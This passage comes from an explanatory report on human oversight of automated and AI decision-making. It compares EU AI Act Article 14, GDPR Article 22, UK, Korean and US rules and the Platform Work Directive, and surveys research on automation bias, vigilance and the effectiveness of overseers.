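Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date may keep selling identical units without meeting Article 14. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Other providers have a reason to bring a system to market before the deadline and then leave its design unchanged, even if a redesign would make it easier to oversee.

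Article 14 may apply only in part to some regulated products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are binding rules that supplement the law, to identify cases where product legislation already gives equivalent protection. In those cases it can limit the Act's requirements, including human oversight, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.

### What does "effectively" mean?

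The requirement in paragraph 1 depends mostly on the word "effectively", which the Act doesn't define. The provider has to make effective oversight possible, and the deployer has to assign suitable people. Neither has an express duty to show that their oversight reduces harm. But an authority could argue from paragraph 2 that a measure that has no realistic chance of reducing a risk fails to meet the article's aim.

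Sterz and colleagues tried to fill the gap with four conditions for an effective overseer, which they consider more general and more useful in practice than the Act's account. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Paragraph 4 covers the first two fairly well, through the override, the stop function and the requirements on understanding the system. It does less for self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, the overseer fails this condition however good the controls are. Article 14 does not address intentions, and it is hard to see how a provider could build them into a product.

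Similarly, the provider must enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias but need not prove that the overseer is free of it. This limit is reasonable because the bias also depends on workload, habit and time pressure, which the provider doesn't control. On a lenient reading, a warning in the manual would be enough. The word "remain" supports a stricter reading, in which the system or the training keeps reminding people, since few overseers will remember a warning they read a year ago.

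Article 14 also sets no time limit for intervention and no staffing level, so one person could oversee a single system or fifty. A stop button that takes two seconds to reach may satisfy the wording of paragraph 4 even if harm can occur within half a second. The better argument against such a button is that oversight which always comes too late is neither effective nor proportionate to the system's autonomy.

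Some of this openness is unavoidable, since Article 14 covers exam scoring, credit decisions and robot-assisted surgery, and no single response time or staffing ratio would suit them all. National laws and collective agreements can be more specific, because the Act allows both to give workers more protection when employers use AI. A union could, for example, negotiate a limit on how many systems one overseer has to watch.

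### Objections to relying on people

Critics object that lawmakers have required something people may be unable to do. Sterz and colleagues report that critics point to a lack of evidence that people and AI systems reliably decide better together than either would alone. The critics also fear that a human overseer mainly lends legitimacy to a flawed system. Green, who analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, and other critics want evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on their oversight.

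Sterz and colleagues reply that the record is mixed. Operators have caught errors by automated systems in a number of studies, and researchers are learning which designs help. In one design, a classifier produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The system decides alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. This has made joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. A high-risk system of this kind would still have to let the person reject the whole set, because Article 14 requires that people be able to disregard an output in any situation.

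Article 14 does not require the prior evidence the critics want, though Article 9 may require something close to it in practice. A provider that relies on an overseer to reduce a risk to an acceptable level should have grounds for believing the overseer can do so, and an authority could ask to see those grounds.

A human overseer can be useful even if the AI system performs better on average. It can be enough to recognise the unusual cases in which the system fails, and Sterz and colleagues note the hope that people are better at judging those. This is one response to the related objection that companies often buy AI because they expect it to outperform their experts, then appoint the same experts to supervise it. Griesel and Matschak see a similar tension in applying demanding oversight rules to systems whose economic purpose is to decide autonomously. Outside biometric identification, however,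 Article 14 leaves room for a system to decide most cases without a human check.

Companies may appoint an overseer in name only. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that this person needs real duties. A practitioner writing for the IAPP lists missing documentation of human oversight among the common gaps in deployers' preparations. Better records would let an authority see who was responsible and how they were trained, but a company can also keep good records of ineffective oversight.

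### Official guidance so far

The Commission does not appear to have issued guidelines that interpret Article 14. In January 2026 it planned to develop guidance on high-risk systems during the year (Interoperable Europe, *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act*, 2026). On 19 May, after missing a February deadline, it released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) says that guidelines on the requirements are still to come.

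The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which would cover the design of oversight and the deployer's role in it. It sets no deadline, although Parliament and the Council want support measures in place "in due time". The guidelines are not binding, but member states must take them into account in their rules on penalties, so companies will have good reason to follow them.

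Harmonised standards would give providers more certainty, because a system that complies with them has a legal presumption of conformity. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one for the Act, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Their standard on human oversight is still a draft. In the meantime, providers can consult AESIA's guide, but it is not binding either and predates the amendment. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority, and it is unlikely to rule on Article 14 before the article begins to apply in December 2027.

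## How do other laws define human involvement in automated decisions?

Article 14 of the AI Act is about people who oversee a system. Most other laws on the subject are about individual decisions that affect someone, such as a refused loan or a dismissal, and whether a human had a real part in making them. Some give the affected person a right, while others put a duty on the company that runs the system or protect a particular group of workers.

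### The GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions

A 1978 French data protection law barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this idea from that law through a 1995 EU directive to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

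Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if it has legal effects or affects them "similarly significantly". Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The GDPR lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

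A company may leave such a decision to a machine only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 22 doesn't apply if a human is properly involved before the decision takes effect. Otherwise, a human may have to review the decision afterwards if the affected person asks.

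A company could try to get around the word "solely" in Article 22 by paying an employee to click "approve". The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, tried to prevent this in its 2017 guidelines. Under the guidelines, Article 22 still applies if a reviewer approves every score without considering it. A review after the decision must also be done by someone with the "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", according to EU guidance quoted in a blog post by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

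The Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds companies even if nobody complains. The European Commission later tried to change that reading, according to Rijo. The Dutch data protection authority nevertheless applied it in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The case covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, as Xinhua reported in *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).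 On that view, it would have been too late to offer drivers an appeal after they had lost their income.

### When a score counts as the decision

Sometimes a person makes the final decision but relies almost entirely on a score produced by another organization. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a German bank refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would struggle to get an explanation, because the bank can't explain the score and the agency, which can, isn't responsible for the refusal.

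The judgment didn't set a threshold for "strongly", but it does mean that adding a person at the end of the process isn't enough to make a decision human. Suppose a vendor rated the gearbox workers on speed and errors, and managers nearly always dismissed whoever scored lowest. The vendor could be making automated decisions under Article 22 even though a manager signs each dismissal letter.

Baum and Laux object that Article 22, as worded, depends only on whether a human took part. Having someone sign every decision formally satisfies it, but a well-prepared overseer on the loop, as Article 14 requires, may protect people better. Regulators' guidelines answer part of this objection by requiring that a reviewer have real authority and use it, but this requirement is not in the article's text. The Uber case did not establish how attentive a reviewer has to be, because the Dutch authority found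 that the decisions were fully automated.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK has written the stricter reading into law. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.

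The same Act gives companies more freedom to automate. Solely automated decisions with significant effects are now generally lawful in the UK, with restrictions mainly for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An organisation whose reviewers approve decisions without properly considering them is therefore not necessarily breaking the law, but it must provide these safeguards.

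The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes what a reviewer should do and be able to do:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
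- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions would have had no human involvement. The review must take place before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement.

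Two of the ICO's examples come from the workplace. In one, a machine flags an employee for lateness, but an HR manager is meaningfully involved because they look at the clocking-in records before giving a warning. In the other, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, and the decision is solely automated because nobody reviews the result.

The ICO chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while the decision is being made and determines whether the rules apply. Intervention happens afterwards, at the request of the person affected, and must be able to change the result.

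Parliament chose a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who could have stepped in but never looked at the case would apparently be enough to keep a decision out of that category. Police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. A human may therefore become involved only after the decision has taken effect.

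The ICO published its draft guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the guidance as "forthcoming". The regulator's draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so clearer guidance could help them. The government could also change the criteria by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether particular arrangements count as meaningful.

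### Duties on whoever runs the system

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU AI Act than to the GDPR. It requires businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, or products and services that use it, to have people manage and supervise the system. They must also have plans for managing risk and protecting users and, as far as technically possible, a way to explain results. The Act's list of high-impact areas includes energy, healthcare, transport, hiring and lending, but not factory machinery as such.

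The duty applies whether or not anyone complains about a decision, but the Act itself doesn't specify when the supervisor must act or what would make supervision merely token. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so firms have had little pressure so far to find out how much supervision is enough.

Colorado was going to be the first American state with a broad law of this type. Its 2024 AI Act would have regulated "high-risk" systems, but the state postponed it to 30 June 2026 and then repealed it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

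The new Colorado law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. This is a wider trigger than "solely" because a tool can influence a decision that a person makes, so a company can't escape the law merely by showing that an employee made the final choice. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, lists "meaningful human review" among the new duties, along with notice, explanations and a right to correct data. It also describes a shift from duties attached to the system to duties at the point of decision. In that respect, Colorado has moved away from the EU AI Act and towards the GDPR.

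California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making that also apply from January 2027. They regulate technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble the ICO's, although the two regulators wrote their conditions under different statutes.

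A narrower California law, Senate Bill 1120, took effect in January 2025. It prohibits health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that determination, so the person in the loop must have a professional licence as well as authority within the company.

### Platform workers

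The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, about 43 million in the EU. Article 10 requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any equally harmful decision, be "taken by a human being". The directive has no equivalent of the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent, so a platform can't put automatic dismissal into its terms of service.

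Article 10 also requires platforms to oversee their automated systems and to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how the systems' decisions affect people. Platforms must have enough staff for this work, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not give overseers this protection, although overseers who fear the consequences are unlikely to override many decisions.

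Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must give them a contact person with the authority to discuss it. If the platform suspends an account, it must provide written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. Workers can then request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The Directive doesn't define when human involvement is only a token gesture. A manager who approved every suspension the app proposed might meet the requirement that decisions be "taken by a human being", but would have trouble writing reasons that could be justified in a review.

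*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the platform workers whom Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey can't show how often such systems are wrong overall, but it suggests that many workers lost access to their income before anyone cleared them.

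EU member states had to write the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to an EUobserver survey reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the Directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli wrote that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) noted in November that Germany's upper house had called on the government to present a draft.

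A directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until national law puts it into effect, so a courier in Berlin can't yet rely on Article 10 against a platform. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies directly. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for putting a directive on whistle-blowers into effect late.

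### Why these tests suit a robot's movements poorly

Some automated decisions in the example cell would fit these laws well. If the factory automatically set each worker's pay using cycle times from the scheduling software, it would be doing almost exactly what the ICO describes in its factory example. The arm's movements fit these laws less easily.

All of these tests assume a decision that someone can identify and examine. When a bank refuses a loan, a reviewer can read the file before the letter goes out. The arm, by contrast, keeps changing its speed and path as it reaches for a shaft and the worker's hand moves. If it updated its path ten times a second, it would make 288,000 updates in an eight-hour shift, and a reviewer who spent one second on each would need 80 hours. The factory could instead ask for approval once per movement, such as before the arm picks up a part, but the approval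 would be out of date if the worker then reached into the path, as may happen.

It is also doubtful whether a movement is a decision about a person. In the ICO's draft, a decision involves evaluating personal information, so a system that only applies a rule set by a human doesn't make one. The safety function probably only applies such a rule, because it slows the arm at a distance an engineer has chosen. The vision system comes closer to making a decision because it predicts where a particular worker's hands will be, but its prediction concerns the next moment of a movement, not the worker's pay, job or access to a service. A single change of path has no legal effect and affects the worker significantly only if the arm hits them, and nobody can tell in advance which of the 288,000 updates will lead to that.

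The remedies don't carry over to robots either. A bank can reconsider a refusal, and a platform can restore a driver's account and compensate them for lost earnings. A worker with a crushed finger can also claim compensation, but no reviewer can undo the injury.

The ICO has good reasons not to count spot checks and design work as meaningful involvement when the decision is about a person. An applicant whose file nobody opened gains nothing from a careful check of someone else's, and the system's designer knew nothing about that applicant. Both kinds of work are useful for the robot arm, because people can correct its fastest reactions only in advance. Suppose an engineer reviews a sample of near misses and increases the distance at which the arm slows down. By the ICO's criteria, the engineer would not have been meaningfully involved in any of the movements this change makes safer.

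## What separates effective oversight from nominal oversight?

Nominal oversight exists on paper or in an interface but could not change a harmful outcome. Effective oversight reduces harm. The EU's data protection supervisor similarly calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

Effective and nominal oversight can look the same from outside. If an overseer hasn't intervened for a month, the system may have made no mistakes, or the overseer may have missed them all. To tell these cases apart, an employer has to know what the job demands of a person and how often people in that position catch errors.

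### What an overseer needs

A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if they know about the risk, are able to act and want to. Sterz and colleagues build on this intuition in the four conditions already compared with Article 14. Each can fail while the others hold:

- *Causal power*, the power to change the outcome, is missing if the overseer of the example cell sees the arm pick up a wrong gear and presses a stop button that is broken. A control like this is a "pseudo-option", because the overseer only seems to have a choice.
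- *Epistemic access*, or sufficient knowledge of the situation, is missing if someone has loaded the gear tray in the wrong order and the screen shows only tray positions. The overseer is alert and has a working button but no reason to press it.
- *Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and follow through. An overseer who hasn't slept for a day may read a warning, understand it and mean to stop the arm, but nod off before reaching the button.
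- *Fitting intentions* are missing if a racist who oversees a university's admissions software deliberately overrules it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer has power, knowledge and self-control, and uses them to do harm.

Self-control doesn't require slow deliberation. If an overseer sees a robot milliseconds away from injuring someone and hits the stop button by reflex, Sterz and colleagues count that as a decision. The overseer may still lack causal power, because an option that lasts a split second may be gone before anyone can use it.

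Oversight can be more or less effective, and how effective it needs to be depends on the setting. With software that ranks university applicants, for example, it might be enough for the overseer to disregard a flawed ranking and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how effective oversight must be in any particular job.

Working conditions can undermine an overseer who started out well. A duty to write a report after every override may make people more careful, but it may also stop them from overriding an output when they can't easily explain what is wrong with it. People in badly designed jobs sometimes override good outputs just to feel needed. Others have conflicting roles. If the worker in the example cell earns a bonus for each finished gearbox and also oversees the arm, every stop costs them money.

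### Judging oversight by the harm it prevents

The four conditions describe the overseer but don't measure how much harm that person prevents, which is how Gaube and colleagues judge oversight. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and describes three increasingly demanding ways oversight can succeed.

The least demanding form of oversight is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. If the vision system in the example cell can't recognise a part, it could pause the arm and ask the worker to place the part by hand. The worker has to understand what the arm was doing but doesn't have to notice that something is wrong.

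In error detection, the worker gets no such prompt. The vision system selects a wrong gear, the arm carries on, and the worker has to notice the mistake. Synergy requires the worker to reject the wrong gears and accept the right ones, so that the worker and the system together make fewer mistakes than either would alone. At this level the worker's errors count too, since a needless intervention can do damage.

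One person can rarely provide all the oversight a system needs, so Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people watch individual outputs and can halt or change them before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns over days or weeks and then retrain the system, redesign it or change the task. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order retraining.

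In the example cell, the worker might reject a gear, an engineer might discover that most wrong gears appear during the night shift, and a safety officer might suspend the vision system until its provider fixes it. The engineer can find this pattern only if the worker's rejections are logged.

Adding overseers does not necessarily make oversight more effective. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found a risk of diffused responsibility, in which each person can assume the other is checking.

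### Why most alarms can be false

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which separates two factors that a simple count of mistakes combines: *sensitivity*, or how well someone can tell faulty outputs from good ones, and the *response threshold*, or how much evidence they need before they flag an output as faulty. Two inspectors with equal sensitivity can stop a production line at very different rates because their thresholds differ.

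Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the standard formulas. Let *H* be the hit rate, which here is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags, and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of good outputs that they flag by mistake. The function Z converts a proportion into a position on a bell-shaped curve. Then:

sensitivity *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

threshold *c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

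A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means that the person wants more evidence before raising an alarm.

Suppose that 10 of a robot's 10,000 work cycles are faulty, and the overseer catches 80% of the faults but wrongly flags 5% of the good cycles. The overseer then raises 8 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so only about one alarm in 63 is real. If a cycle takes a minute, the overseer stops the robot about 24 times in an eight-hour shift and finds a real fault once every two or three shifts.

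This overseer has a *d′* of about 2.5. If they start to demand more evidence but get no better at telling good cycles from faulty ones, the theory predicts the following results:

| Good cycles flagged | Faults caught (of 10) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 | about 500 | 1 in 63 |
| 1% | 5.6 | about 100 | 1 in 19 |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | about 10 | 1 in 5 |

The alarms become more believable, but the overseer misses most of the faults. To catch 8 faults with only 10 false alarms, the overseer would need a *d′* of about 3.9. Better cameras, displays or tests might achieve that, but more effort from the overseer probably wouldn't.

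When there are 62 false alarms for every real one, an overseer has good reason to doubt the next, and so do the colleagues who have to wait while the robot restarts. Human-factors researchers call this loss of trust the "cry-wolf effect". The overseer will probably raise the threshold for an alarm, perhaps without noticing, and watch each cycle less closely because doing so rarely reveals a real problem. The arithmetic is the same if software raises the alarms and a person only checks them.

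Some experimental evidence suggests that people are less inclined to report a mismatch when mismatches are rare. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 78 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI system. When half of the pairs showed different men, participants had little or no bias. When only 10% or 5% did, they leaned considerably towards answering "same", although nobody had told them the proportions. Their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. The estimates are rough, because each person saw only four mismatched pairs in the 10% condition and two in the 5% condition.

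The calculation also assumes agreement on what counts as a fault. This is reasonable for a wrong gear but often not for an unfair decision. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool that selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the standard the tool's provider sets in their example. The overseer at the company using the tool may disagree, since inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, and it isn't clear that the provider's standard binds the overseer. Without an agreed standard, nobody can say whether the overseer has missed an error.

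### Watching machines that seldom fail

These difficulties long predate AI. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed signals on long watches. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues consider people poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

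In a 1983 paper, "Ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but then rely on people to step in when the automation fails. The operator gets less practice because the machine does the routine work, yet needs more skill because only the difficult cases are left to them. Gaube and colleagues see the same dilemma with AI. They cite a 2025 colonoscopy study that examined whether doctors lose skill after working with AI.

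A reliable system makes its overseers less attentive. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, they may develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A worker who has watched a robot arm fit the correct gear 5,000 times has rightly learned that it is reliable, but becomes a worse overseer as a result.

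### How well people catch an AI system's errors

Recent experiments suggest that people catch some AI errors but miss many others. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, 94 people recruited through universities compared 192 pairs of faces. For three quarters of the pairs, they saw advice from an AI system that was right about 93% of the time. On average they did better with advice than without it, but when the advice was wrong they did worse than people do without advice. As a group, they did not outperform the system alone. The researchers told participants at different points that the system was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, but this made no clear difference to how well they handled wrong advice.

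Professional training doesn't fully protect people from following wrong AI advice. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 paper on medical AI, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly protect the clinicians from following it.

People can miss an error even when the right answer is in front of them. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check one grade each. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers randomly attributed the grade to either a colleague or an AI system.

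When the work deserved an 8, teachers who thought they were checking a colleague's grade ended up about 1.4 points away from the fair grade on average. The AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference. So most of the remaining error did not come from the AI label. Teachers were reluctant to move far from any grade they had been given, and the label made them more reluctant when that grade was harsh.

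The deference to harsh AI grades appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. An employer's keenest AI users may therefore not be its best overseers.

### When people add their own bias

Overseers can also go wrong by rejecting good advice. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would prevent an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first asked 528 people to do sums for five minutes and to play a game in which they could share the proceeds of a loan with the lender or keep them. They used the results to train two kinds of AI system to predict how well someone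 would perform. The "generic" systems took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" ones did not.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair, as if hiring or lending to them. About a third worked alone, a third had the generic system's advice and a third had the fair system's. Their pay depended on how well one of their choices had performed. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

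The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women. That preference disappeared among users of the fair system. The generic system strongly favoured men, and its users discriminated against women. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet nobody followed the advice closely. Even when one candidate's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the system's recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a system's advice, rather than automation bias. The generic system still influenced the professionals enough to make their choices discriminatory, and they applied their own preferences when using either system.

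These overseers could reject any recommendation and knew about the bias, but many seem to have lacked a fitting intention, or at least a clear idea of what the role required. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants saw themselves as representing their employer, put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The payment scheme may have encouraged this attitude, because it rewarded them for picking strong performers and not for being fair. The experiment can't show what they would have done if they had been paid to be fair.

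### What accuracy scores can hide

An interface can change how people make judgments without changing how often they are right. In Benk and Miller's experiment, 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group worked alone. Three groups saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and two of these also had explanations or tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

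All five groups were about equally accurate. But the three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme than the people working alone, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. The group without recommendations kept roughly the same threshold as the people working alone and took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge didn't prevent the shift.

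This matters to an overseer because different errors cause different harms. In a forensic laboratory, a lower threshold for declaring a match leads to more false accusations, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

A friendlier system can have a similar effect. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026) compares a neutral AI adviser with one that came across as socially perceptive. Participants were more willing to agree with the perceptive adviser but no better at knowing when they should. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 32.3% of the time with the perceptive adviser, compared with 24.2% with the neutral one. They also gave up a wrong answer for a correct one more often, 39.4% of the time compared with 26.3%.

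In 2024, Vaccaro and co-authors combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person alone outperformed the AI alone. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with large language models found possible benefits for some tasks, but the results were very uncertain.

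However, most of these experiments count every mistake equally. A person who makes ten needless but harmless corrections and prevents one disaster would score badly but might be an excellent overseer.

### Oversight at work

Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer, and some of it is more encouraging. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, describes a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of staff who screened reports of child maltreatment with the help of a risk score. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had the information in the report itself, so they did not depend entirely on the score.

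Software developers now oversee a lot of work by AI agents, which write and change code for them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the result. When the agent's code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This saves time, but code can pass its tests and still not work. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

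Time pressure may push people towards such shortcuts. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which four groups of three people oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses.

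### Legitimacy before the accident, blame after it

Ben Green argued in 2022 that oversight policies can do harm. If a government agency can promise that a person will catch an algorithm's mistakes, it no longer has to show that the algorithm is good enough to use. If the person can't catch them, the policy has made a flawed system look acceptable without making it safer.

Green had already seen oversight go wrong in a 2019 experiment with Yiling Chen on how people use risk scores to judge defendants awaiting trial. Participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Green instead proposes institutional oversight, in which an organisation must first justify using the algorithm.

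The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where something goes wrong and the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The four conditions help explain why this is unjust. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and they treat each as necessary. An overseer who lacks any one of them is therefore not responsible for failing to prevent the harm. This applies to the worker in the example cell when a collision is over before they can react, even if the factory's records name them as the overseer.

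### Can better design, selection and organisation make oversight work?

The usual explanation for why people fail at oversight is that organisations set it up badly. If so, organisations could improve oversight by changing the interface, choosing and training overseers more carefully, or reorganising the work.

The evidence is strongest for design. Benk and Miller's participants kept an independent threshold when they could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide seems to reduce the influence of the system's answer, although people like such systems less. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) finds that warnings reduced the bias that non-experts picked up from AI in a simulated medical task. But warnings have limits, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment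 had also received one. More information doesn't always help either. When Kokje and colleagues added a score for how similar two faces were in their third experiment, with 75 participants, performance improved by about 1% overall. The score made no significant difference where overseers most need help, in cases where the AI was wrong.

Selecting capable overseers is promising but mostly untested. In each condition of Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, between 30 and 40 of the 94 participants scored higher than the AI. Some were probably lucky, since each score was based on only 48 pairs, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone could have identified the good performers beforehand. Training may also help. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had practised on a system's errors became better at spotting them, but they also report that training has helped inconsistently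 across studies.

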